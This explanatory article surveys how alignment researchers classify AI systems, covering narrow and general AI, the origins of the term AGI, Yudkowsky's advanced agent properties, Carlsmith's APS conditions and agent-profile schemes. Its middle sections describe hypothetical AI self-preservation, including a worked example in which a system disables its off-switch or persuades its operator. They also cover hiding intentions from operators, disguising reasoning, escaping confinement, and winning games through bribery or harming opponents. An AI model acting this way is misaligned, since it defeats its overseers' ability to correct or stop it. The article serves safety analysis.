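# Narrow and general AI: how alignment researchers classify the breadth of a system's abilities

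## What narrow, general and advanced AI mean

Researchers often sort artificial intelligence systems by the range of problems they can handle. A narrow AI is competent in one or a few areas, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and cannot learn others on its own. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could learn and plan across a wide range of areas, including ones its makers never prepared it for. The difference is one of degree, and researchers disagree about where to place today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

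The division matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, because a system's abilities determine which safety problems it can cause. A chess program with a badly chosen objective just plays badly, but a system that understands that it runs on a computer that somebody can switch off raises a problem that even the best chess program doesn't. The best-known classification written with such problems in mind is a set of pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. They date from about 2015 to 2017, before large language models came into wide use, so the existing systems they mention are mostly game-playing programs.

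### Domains, and the bee and the beaver

A domain is a class of problems with its own set of options. In chess, the options are the legal moves, while in driving they are steering, braking and accelerating. Skill at choosing chess moves doesn't help with driving.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* explains narrowness by comparing bees and beavers with humans. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can get ideas from looking at the other's work. A human can look at both and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The bee is narrow because, although it is very good at building hives, it can't work in the beaver's domain or combine the two.

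Yudkowsky groups narrow AI with animals. A program may play Go superbly, or even learn a variety of Atari video games with little preparation, and still be unable to learn what a mobile phone is, what the Internet is, or how a phone gives access to the Internet. The Atari program learns only within one family of problems, so a system can acquire new skills and still be narrow.

Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* defines an AGI as a machine with some form of the "significantly more generally applicable" intelligence that separates humans from chimpanzees. People can drive cars and do algebra, although nothing like either existed in the environment where human brains evolved, and evolution has had no time to adapt the brain to them. The brain must therefore be able to learn domains for which it has no instinct.

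This definition is based on an observation about what humans manage to learn and doesn't depend on how they learn it. It is attractive because people with rival theories of the brain can all use it. But it has no threshold or unit of measurement, which is one reason others, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, have tried to develop formal measures of intelligence.

A system's breadth is the range of domains or abilities in which it reaches some stated level of performance. Its depth is how well it performs within one of them, usually compared with people.

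### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was discussing arms races and warned that fully automated weapons production would make confrontations between equal powers unstable. He used the phrase for the kind of AI that could run such production. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition, which covers systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in essentially any phase of an operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

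The term was later coined a second time, independently, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities. In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls dropping their working title, "Real AI", as too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

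Goertzel also explains why the editors did not choose "strong AI", the obvious alternative. Its opposite is "weak AI", an odd name for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds, not about what they can do.

The book's definition differs from Gubrud's in ways that still cause problems. Goertzel and Pennachin required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. Gubrud said nothing about self-understanding, but he required something close to human-level performance, which Goertzel and Pennachin did not. A slow, clumsy machine that could learn anything would therefore meet the book's definition but not Gubrud's.

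Since then, people have come to use the term AGI even more loosely. Burnell and colleagues observe that it is often shorthand for highly capable AI systems of various kinds. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence or to ask whether a machine is conscious. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, finds that writers also often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

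That same month, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Without one, readers cannot tell what evidence would count against the claim.

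### Four questions that the word runs together

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to follow once four questions are apart:

1. How many things can the system do?
2. How well does it do them?
3. Can it learn to do new ones?
4. What means can it use to act?

Breadth and depth are the easiest to tell apart. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which could barely form a sentence but produced text on almost any subject. A system can improve on one scale without improving on the other, so calling one system "more intelligent" than another is ambiguous unless the speaker says which scale they mean.

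The ability to learn is separate from both. A phone with a chess program, a translator and a route planner has a fair range of abilities, but it gains a new one only when somebody installs it. A test of present abilities would rank the phone above a newborn child, who can do almost nothing yet but can learn nearly anything.

The same language model can run behind a chat window, where it can only return text, or inside a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. In a harness it might run programs and send emails, which it could otherwise only describe, even though its training is the same. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may not separate cleanly. They acknowledge that this makes the intelligence credited to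 a model depend awkwardly on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. This seems tolerable for safety purposes, because an email does the same damage whether the ability to send it is credited to the model or to the harness.

A system's means are limited both by its tools and by the set of actions it can consider. A Go program chooses among legal moves, and making it stronger at Go does not add any other kind of action. By contrast, a system acting in the real world at large could in principle try anything that works.

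Several of the opinions in Musser's article are compatible if breadth, learning and depth are treated as separate questions. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with language models, because the set of things one could ask of them became open-ended. That is mainly a claim about breadth. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire Internet first, which is a complaint about learning. Goertzel's objection is chiefly about depth. He has used Astra and reports that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. All three could be correct about the machines and still disagree about which of these facts should determine whether a system is called "general", a disagreement no experiment will settle.

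### General does not mean human-level

Being general is different from being about as good as a person, but the two are easy to confuse because humans are the only known example of intelligence this general. Evolution added whatever makes general learning possible to an ape that could already walk, throw things and outwit its rivals. Humans therefore have both the general ability and the specialized ones, and nobody can tell from humans alone how much of their performance depends on each.

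An engineered system need not have the same combination of abilities. It might learn as wide a range of subjects as a person does but perform worse at most of them, because it lacks the specialized faculties that evolution gave people. There is also no reason for generality to stop at the human level, which Goertzel told Musser is "an arbitrary point." People write software with brains that evolved for quite different work, and they make many mistakes. A machine that could build itself a specialized faculty for programming, and then others for other subjects, might be more general than any human.

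The argument shows that a mind could in principle be general but weak, not that anyone has built or will build one. Early language models are the natural candidates, but whether they qualify depends on how much weight one gives to learning compared with breadth.

Some researchers keep the human standard. Burnell and colleagues treat human capabilities as the key reference point for both breadth and depth, since a system with every human cognitive ability would plainly be a milestone. They also concede that parts of human cognition may have no relevance to machines, and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack. The human standard is sensible as a measure but risky as a definition, because a system might score below most people on most tests and already be able to learn that it has operators and an off-switch. Waiting for "human-level" results before worrying about that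 ability would mean acting too late.

### General does not mean able to solve everything

No physical system solves every problem, and humans are better at some of the problems they can solve than at others. They learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier, as Yudkowsky notes on Arbital. Goertzel considers this a weakness of his own term, because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others, so "general" can only mean "more general".

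One can even construct problems that a trivial program solves but no general intelligence can. A secure hash function turns a string of characters into a code from which nobody can feasibly work backwards. Suppose someone picks a long random string, publishes its code, and writes a small program that only prints the original string. The program correctly identifies the string that produced the code, which a superintelligence could not do without looking inside the program or tricking its owner.

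Humans cannot reverse hash functions either, yet they learn vastly more domains than chimpanzees do. That gap needs an explanation whether or not perfect generality is possible, and the explanation may apply to machines as well. A sceptic therefore cannot conclude from such limits that general intelligence does not exist and that there are only different systems good at different things.

### What "advanced" means

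Yudkowsky chose the word "advanced" because neither "general" nor "human-level" marks the point at which alignment research becomes necessary. On Arbital, he applies it to AI powerful enough that the safety methods devised for advanced agents become relevant, and that such agents could be decisive in events on the largest scale. The first half of this definition is circular, and he calls the word an informal placeholder. He doesn't give necessary and sufficient conditions because a system could become this powerful by several routes, including learning new domains, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and devising strategies that nobody foresaw. Informally, he means AI "we need to take seriously", whatever its design.

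He defends what can look like evasion by saying that arguments over labels distract from effects. He suggests telling a student who has proved that machines are never truly intelligent that the label hardly matters if the machine is building a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a star to capture its energy.

The word "advanced" is easier to defend when it is tied to a particular problem. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that tries to stop people from switching it off. This isn't a concern until the machine knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing the switch would keep it from achieving its other goals. Whether a system is advanced in general has no clear answer, but researchers can investigate whether it is advanced enough to have a reason to resist shutdown. When he wrote the longer Arbital page, Yudkowsky judged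 machine learning to be nowhere near that point, but this judgement was about the systems of the time and is not part of the definition.

General intelligence is one of the advanced properties, because a system able to learn new domains could learn about its own off-switch. Yudkowsky also counts an AI as advanced if it could design proteins and do engineering well enough to bootstrap molecular nanotechnology (the construction of machines atom by atom), however poorly it performed at everything else. Such a system might be quite narrow by the usual standards, but in his view alignment researchers would still have to take it seriously.

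## Which properties make a system matter for alignment

Classifying a system by the safety problems it could cause requires a list of abilities to check for. Arbital has a list of these abilities, called advanced agent properties, each of which makes some alignment problem a real concern once a system has it. Yudkowsky cares less about neat definitions than about correctly predicting which thresholds in AI development lead to which real-world abilities, and so to which problems.

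Researchers may need to have solved a problem before any system acquires the matching property, so the list is a poor guide to when to start work, and he doesn't offer it for that purpose. For example, it would be a bad idea to begin studying deception on a system that has just become able to deceive its operators. Anyone using the list should ask what a system might acquire in its next round of training as well as what it can do now.

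### Absolute and relative thresholds

Yudkowsky divides the properties by whether they depend on how capable humans are. A system that knows it runs on a computer has crossed an absolute threshold, because this knowledge would matter just as much if humans were twice as clever. Thinking of plans that no human would think of is a relative threshold, because better human planners would raise it. The table lists the main properties on Arbital with the problems they bring.

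| Property | Threshold | Alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism across domains | Absolute | The system can find harmful means to a harmless goal. If its operators forbid one, it can switch to another. |
| Strategic awareness | Absolute | The system can work out that shutdown or modification would interfere with its goals. |
| Modelling other agents | Absolute | The system may foresee its programmers' objections and hide facts about itself. |
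| General intelligence | Absolute | The system can acquire abilities that nobody built in. |
| Self-improvement | Absolute | The system can acquire abilities that it lacked when its developers tested it. |
| Large gains beyond the domains of training and testing | Absolute | Behaviour that was safe during testing may become unsafe. |
| Strong optimisation of parts that can represent large programs | Absolute | Goal-seeking processes that nobody designed may form inside the system. |
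| Pivotal material capabilities | Absolute | One engineering ability may give a decisive advantage, whatever else the system can do. |
| Cognitive uncontainability | Relative | People cannot list the system's options and so cannot check them all beforehand. |
| Realistic psychological modelling | Relative | The system can show its operators what they hope to see, or manipulate them. |
| Gains too rapid for people to respond to | Relative | Several safety failures may happen at once. |
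| Strongly superhuman psychological or material skill | Relative | The system may win a conflict that it enters with few resources. |
| Epistemic and instrumental efficiency | Relative | The system can anticipate any tactic that people have thought of. |
| General superintelligence | Relative | All of the problems above arise. |

Several entries are listed because they lead to others. General intelligence is the most obvious route to the rest, especially to abilities that nobody deliberately programmed. Self-improvement is another route. Some hypotheses imply that a system needs at least basic general intelligence before it can improve itself, but Yudkowsky regards this as unproven and treats the two as separate properties. Programming skill might be enough for a system to start improving itself. It might also help the system disguise its reasoning from the people inspecting it, which he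 calls cognitive steganography.

Modelling other agents also raises a moral problem, because predicting a person very accurately might require a model so detailed that the model itself deserves moral concern. Yudkowsky calls mistreating such a model "mindcrime".

His example of strong optimisation is natural selection. Strings of DNA can encode a vast range of chemical machinery, and selection among them went on long enough to produce humans, who have goals of their own. Training a neural network is also a search through possible machinery. If the network can represent large programs and the search is powerful enough, the trained network might contain something that pursues goals, even though its developers never put it there.

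### Why a system might avoid its off-switch

According to Arbital, resistance to shutdown becomes a concern when a system has both strategic awareness and consequentialism that extends across domains.

Consequentialism here means choosing actions by their predicted consequences, not the ethical theory of the same name. A consequentialist system has some estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given action X, and picks an X that makes Y likely. Strategic awareness means having a world-model that covers the system's own situation, including facts such as "I run on computing hardware" and "I stop running if somebody switches my hardware off".

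Suppose a system with both properties has the goal of finishing a long calculation. If it keeps running, it will finish with probability 0.9, and if somebody switches it off, it won't finish. The system estimates a 0.5 probability that an operator will switch it off tonight. Leaving the switch alone therefore gives a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of finishing, while disabling the switch gives 0.9. A system that picks whichever action makes success most likely will disable the switch if it can, even if it has no fear of death.

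Forbidding the action doesn't remove the system's reason for taking it. If the system could reduce the chance of a shutdown to 0.1 by talking to the operator, its chance of finishing would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and persuasion would become its best remaining option. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, and it is why he expects a growing list of prohibitions to work badly against an increasingly powerful consequentialist.

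The argument fails if either property is missing. A chess program chooses moves by their consequences, but its model of the world includes only pieces and squares, not its off switch. Another program might contain every fact about its own hardware but only recite those facts when asked, without using them to choose anything.

The system's consequentialism must also extend across domains, because the switch lies outside the domain of the calculation. Yudkowsky's example is a system that escapes from its computer by manipulating its memory so that the circuits imitate a mobile phone signal. To find this plan, the system must connect its memory accesses with radio signals, the signals with phones, the phones with the Internet, and the Internet with more computing power, and each of these links belongs to a different body of knowledge. It must also understand that people on the Internet will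 try to stop it if they notice.

A system would probably acquire both properties through general intelligence, because a general learner can find out about its own off-switch, and Yudkowsky thinks that planning across so many domains probably requires generality. But a general learner could lack either property. It might never encounter the facts about its own situation, or it might learn them but not choose its actions by their consequences. A system could also become strategically aware before it is broadly competent. Arbital allows that a system might roughly understand that its programmers have power over it and that its goals depend on its continued existence before it can model phones or Internet security. It would then have a reason to avoid shutdown but know very little about how to do so.

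A test of breadth therefore can't replace a test for the two properties. A high score for breadth is a warning that they may be present or may soon appear, but a low score is only weak reassurance, since a developer who wants a useful assistant could tell the system that it is a program with operators.

### When people can't foresee what a system will do

A system is cognitively uncontainable within a domain when people can't effectively imagine or search through all its options there. Noughts and crosses is containable, because a person can work through every possible game. Beating a particular human at the game is not containable in this way, because the opponent might take a bribe or lose concentration.

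Greater intelligence doesn't always produce surprises. Yudkowsky asks whether extra computing power would improve on the best solution found so far. Some problems have only one good solution, and the other candidates are all equally poor, so they give no clue to where it is. A very capable system might do no better than a person on such a problem. Uncontainability is a danger in rich domains, where further searching keeps finding better answers.

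There is also a strong form, in which people don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise a solution even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century given the blueprint of a modern air conditioner couldn't have told that the machine would cool a room. Nobody in the tenth century could have set a sensible upper limit on twentieth-century technology. The strong form defeats the safety measure of having people approve each plan before the system carries it out, because approval helps only if they can tell what the plan will do.

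Yudkowsky regards human psychology as a rich domain too. A system with realistic models of people could guess which results its operators expect and display those results. If it realised that they would modify it after discovering its later intentions, it would have a reason to hide those intentions, as in the off-switch case. He mentions one possible precaution, a "behaviorist" AI with a deliberately reduced ability to model minds.

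Efficiency is a more exact property. An agent is efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer can't predict its mistakes. Epistemic efficiency concerns the agent's estimates, and instrumental efficiency concerns its choices. An efficient agent might still be far off about the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but the observer couldn't predict whether its estimate would be too high or too low. An observer who could predict that would know something the agent had failed to take into account.

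An agent that is efficient relative to the whole of human civilisation can use any tactic a human can think of and anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. Researchers therefore can't rely on a safety plan that requires the agent to overlook a tactic they have noticed. If they can see that the agent would benefit from pretending to cooperate, the agent can see it too.

One Arbital definition describes a superintelligence as a system that is strictly better than all humans at every cognitive problem. No machine could meet this definition literally, because humans already play some simple games perfectly. The description in the list of properties avoids this problem by requiring strongly superhuman performance in many domains and efficiency in every domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient at the game without being superhuman.

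Some of Yudkowsky's claims about what superhuman skill would achieve are much less secure than these definitions. He compares a powerful AI to a Go player who gives the human champion a two-stone advantage and still wins. He suggests that such an AI might talk its way out of confinement, or defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. The rules of Go fix how much skill makes up for two stones, and players can measure it, but no one has measured how much intelligence makes up for an army. The comparison shows that skill can outweigh a material disadvantage, but gives no reason to think that it would outweigh the world's armed forces.

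### Extreme power or intermediate power

A reader's comment on Arbital objects that Yudkowsky shifts between the view that researchers can or should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter points out that Yudkowsky often describes problems as hard because an agent is not yet epistemically efficient, especially in its predictions of human behaviour.

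The two kinds of system call for different safety measures, and measures designed for one may be useless for the other. A system that is excellent at engineering but poor at predicting people might do something that horrifies its operators because it failed to foresee their reaction. An efficient system would have foreseen the reaction, so its operators would need to worry about how it uses that prediction.

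The comment responded to a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI with uneven abilities. It could invent nanotechnology, but its makers had forbidden it to model human minds in detail. He used this example to argue that safety theory could matter before a system became epistemically efficient. The commenter found the passage misleading because it presented as a side case something that much of Yudkowsky's other writing treats as central.

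Yudkowsky answers part of the objection in the list itself. He describes efficiency as sufficient for several dangerous abilities but explicitly not necessary, and the absolute thresholds don't require a system to be better than people at anything. Someone can therefore use the off-switch case without assuming a superintelligence. The rest of the objection stands. The list doesn't give the order in which the properties will arrive, so researchers can't tell from it which combinations to prepare for first. The commenter doubted most of Yudkowsky's specific views about which tasks would be easy or hard for machines, and wanted methods of control that work across a wide range of abilities. That seems safer when nobody can predict the order.

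### A narrow system with a pivotal ability

Arbital's entry on pivotal material capabilities separates breadth from danger most clearly. The protein-designing AI that Yudkowsky counts as advanced reaches its pivotal ability in three stages. It learns to predict how a protein will fold, works backwards to design proteins that fold as required, and then solves enough engineering problems to use those proteins to build molecular machines, which build better ones.

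He suggests that the second stage may be easier than it looks, because a designer can choose proteins that fold in strong, predictable ways and doesn't have to predict the awkward ones found in nature. The argument depends mostly on the third stage. Prediction alone, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does, gives nobody a decisive advantage, and it is an open question whether a system that is narrow in other respects could do engineering on that scale. Proteins aren't essential, since ordinary factories that could copy themselves might also be pivotal, given more time. Molecular machines would work faster and could use atoms as an unlimited supply of identical parts.

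Another commenter asked whether a system has to meet both halves of the definition of "advanced" or only one. The protein designer could meet one half by being decisive in world events. But its world-model might not include its operators or an off-switch, so most of the safety theory about deception and shutdown wouldn't apply to it. The danger would come from the people using it, or from a design that did something they had not anticipated. Classifying a system only as "advanced" would not show whether that theory applies to it.

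A system can also be broad without being very dangerous. It might write competent text on thousands of subjects, and so outscore the protein designer on any test of breadth, yet never choose its words for their effect on the world.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

A shorter scheme comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to examine one argument: that people will build systems which seek power in unintended ways, and that this could end with humanity permanently losing control of its future. He therefore needed to specify which systems the argument was about. He calls them APS systems, for the three conditions they meet:

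- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

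Agentic planning and strategic awareness closely resemble the two properties in the off-switch case, and Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's pages for both. Carlsmith adds advanced capability because a system might have a reason to seek power but be too weak to cause concern.

He counts a system as a planner if it behaves enough like one that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It need not contain an explicit objective, maximise anything or have long-term goals, and a program that only answers questions can qualify. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a planner, while thermostats and forest fires don't. He was undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because its long, flexible strategies didn't show whether it was representing their consequences. A language model doesn't qualify just because it writes an excellent business plan on request, since it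 has produced a plan but hasn't chosen its output to promote an objective of its own.

For strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system's models would let it answer certain questions about as well as a human could. These include what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its models cover only the Go board. The system must also use the same models when it makes plans, so a language model could give good answers and still fail. This makes strategic awareness hard to test from outside, because a conversation can reveal what a system knows but not whether that knowledge affects its choices.

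The protein designer shows the main disagreement between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky. It meets Carlsmith's first condition but might meet neither of the other two, in which case it falls outside his argument, while Yudkowsky would still count it as advanced. Carlsmith's reason is that harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to limit. A power-seeking system would try to spread and find ways around the people containing it, while nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does neither. This is a good reason to treat power-seeking systems as a separate problem, but a weaker reason to worry less about the protein designer, because people can contain passive damage only if they have time to act.

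He also thinks that people who contrast AGI with narrow AI easily blur the difference between learning a task and being able to do it. His own scheme avoids the word "general". An APS system could be superhuman at hacking and mediocre elsewhere, provided that it planned and understood its situation. He admits that his capability threshold is imprecise and low enough to include some systems that would pose little threat. He had never heard of a threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists.

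Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that people would have little use for APS systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level systems had then reached, and specialised machines may need less of either. But many valuable tasks do seem to benefit from both, and the easiest way to build a useful system might produce a strategically aware planner. He put the probability that APS systems would be possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%. In 2021 he judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That judgment applied to models such as GPT-3 and is little evidence about those of 2026.

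### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agent profile

Carlsmith's conditions identify one kind of system, but regulators have to deal with every kind, including those that could do only modest damage, so they may want to grade systems by degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe an AI agent by its position on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call this an agentic profile, and draw up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

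Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide it into six levels, adapting the scale that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. At level 0, the system does only what its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At level 3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both aligned and significantly limited.

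Goal complexity also runs from zero to five. An agent at the first level pursues a single goal fairly directly. By the fourth, it can break a goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another, and at the fifth it can generate its own goals without a fixed limit. A goal is more complex if it has more steps, more objectives, or restrictions, as in "achieve X without letting Y happen". One rough measure is the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with the time people need for the same work.

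Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive its environment and affect it. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and on where it acts. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or carry out what it produces. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly. The two factors combine to give a grade from 0 to 5:

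| Where the agent acts | It can only observe | It can change a little | It can make large, lasting changes | It has nearly full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mediated environment | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical environment | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A weak agent in the physical world thus gets the same grade as a moderately powerful one that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades as a rule of thumb for use before deployment, and say the relative weights may need to change between uses. A model's profile also changes with its tools and surroundings, so anyone who connects a model to a bank account has to classify it again.

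Generality is only one of the four scales, so the profile separates breadth from the power to do damage. A power grid controller could score low on generality and high on efficacy. But the profile has no scale for strategic awareness, so anyone using it for alignment would have to add one. Two systems could receive the same four grades even though only one of them had a world-model that included its operators and its off-switch, and only that one could have a reason to avoid shutdown. The omission makes sense for a scheme meant to help set proportionate rules for many products, since developers can observe a system's tools far more easily than its model of itself.

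*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of measuring agents along five dimensions, and again none of them is knowledge of the system's own situation. The dimensions are environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to stay consistent in memory, context and intent. Having a separate dimension for learning helps distinguish what a system can do from what it can learn to do.

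Their survey also shows why the label "agent" can't replace a list of properties. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. A fixed program that completed a task unaided might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. According to Lassiter and Bent, researchers use the word for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective through many steps, and one that adapts over time. These systems need different tests and, in Yudkowsky's terms, bring different problems.

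### Persuasion as a test of one property

Persuasion appears in both Yudkowsky's list and Carlsmith's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. Success in debating tournaments might not carry over to ordinary conversation, so the researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations across various causes.

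The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The researchers then looked at donations to charity, because agreeing with a cause is easier than giving money to it. Relative to a control group, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 percentage points, and AI increased it by 16.6 to 26.0 points (95% confidence interval).

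This is good evidence that AI can outperform experienced professionals at a task on Carlsmith's list. But nineteen people from one firm can't represent every skilled persuader, and the conversations took place in text, which may not suit people who usually work face to face. Carlsmith's condition also requires AI to outperform the best humans at a level that brings significant power, and winning donations in single conversations falls short of that.

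The evidence for realistic psychological modelling is less direct. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and information about what a donation achieves. One effective approach was to give concrete facts about the charity's results. A system could do that well without a detailed model of the person it is talking to, because it has more facts available and produces them quickly. The experiment shows the effect that Yudkowsky worries about, but the cause is uncertain.

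The result also makes efficacy harder to grade. A chatbot without tools works in a mediated environment, where its output affects the world only through people. This limits the damage only to the extent that people judge the output independently. If the chatbot can change their minds more effectively than a professional can, its causal impact is larger than its lack of tools suggests, and it would have to receive a higher grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

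Most of the other properties need separate tests. A system can persuade strangers to support a charity without knowing that it has an off-switch, and success at an assigned task doesn't show whether the system would use the same skill to protect a goal from its operators. The experiment is even further from establishing superintelligence or general efficiency, since both are claims about every cognitive domain and it covered only one.

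## Deciding which domain a system acts in

To tell which of these properties matter for a system, researchers need to know which domain it acts in, because a plan that is impossible in one domain may be easy in another. Two systems with the same job can act in different domains. For example, one program built to win at chess may choose only among legal moves, while another also considers what would happen if its opponent lost concentration.

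### Task, realistic and real-world domains

A task domain is the area a system's makers design it to work in, such as chess or driving. A realistic domain is a task domain that includes the messiness of ordinary life. The real-world domain is all of reality, where anything that works is an option. Arbital's *Real-world domain* uses the example of a robot driver to explain the difference.

Driving is a realistic domain. Events happen continuously instead of in turns, and a robot driver has to respond in real time with imperfect sensors and knowledge. A deer may run into the road or a tyre may burst. But a standard robot driver deals with all of this by steering, accelerating and braking. If it instead started running a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human to drive the car, it would be acting in the real-world domain, because only reality as a whole includes both trading and hiring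 as ways to move a car.

The real-world domain is defined by the range of means open to a system, whereas a domain is realistic because of the conditions the system meets there. A machine can therefore operate in the physical world without acting in the real-world domain. The ordinary robot driver would rate high for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it moves a heavy object among people, but it has only three kinds of action. A program that only exchanges text could act in the real-world domain if it chose its words based on whatever they would lead people to do.

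The difference matters for safety because engineers can thoroughly study a driving robot's three controls. They can't foresee every situation on the road, but they know that the robot will respond with some combination of steering and speed, and that the likely disaster is a crash. They would have no such list of possible actions and likely disasters for a robot that might also trade shares.

According to Arbital, this ability, like most of the other advanced properties, probably follows from general intelligence. But a robot could learn a great deal about finance and still have a planner that compares only steering angles.

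### One game on paper and at a table

As a set of rules, noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to search completely. Two players could fill the nine squares in 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, but play stops when someone completes a line, which reduces the number of possible games to 255,168, according to *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*. The first player wins 131,184 games, the second wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. These figures count a game and its mirror image separately.

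A simple program can go through every one of these games before making its first move. For each possible move, it calculates how much damage a perfect opponent could do next. It works out the opponent's replies the same way, then picks at random among the least dangerous moves. Two players who both do this always draw. Even a faster computer can't beat a player who uses this method, because no winning move exists.

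A game played by two people at a table is also an event in the world, and its result depends on what each player notices, remembers and wants. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess. Most of them would also work for noughts and crosses, though none appears among the 255,168 possible games. A player could annoy the opponent, offer sweets or an easy win next time, alter the board while the opponent looks away, or bribe the referee. More drastically, the player could drug or shoot the opponent, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The last item on the list is to get whatever the win was for in an entirely different way.

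When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it acted only within the abstract game of Go, even though its opponent was a person. Phoning Lee in the middle of the night would have left him tired the next day and made an AlphaGo win more likely. AlphaGo could not consider doing this because it had no model of phones, sleep or people, and it could not learn any domain except Go.

A Go system could try to win by placing a phone call that wakes its human opponent the night before a match. To find that plan, it would have to learn that a human chooses the opposing moves, that this human plays worse when tired, that people who wake in the night are tired the next day, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some Internet services can place calls. The final position on a real Go board has many other causes, including the computers that run the program, the prize money, and the car that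 takes the human player to the match. A planner could use any of them if it understood every link between that cause and the board, as the system that escapes by imitating a phone signal understands each link in its own plan.

### What makes a domain rich

A domain is rich, relative to an observer's intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

1. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best ones.
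2. The known workings of the domain don't let the observer easily set absolute limits on what can happen or on which goals someone could reach.

Chess, as a set of rules, easily meets the first condition. Nobody can search every possible game, and strong programs find moves that grandmasters miss. But a huge search space isn't enough to meet the second condition, and the rules of chess set many absolute limits that even a beginner can rely on against any possible program. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, no player can have more than nine queens, and a king and one bishop cannot checkmate a bare king.

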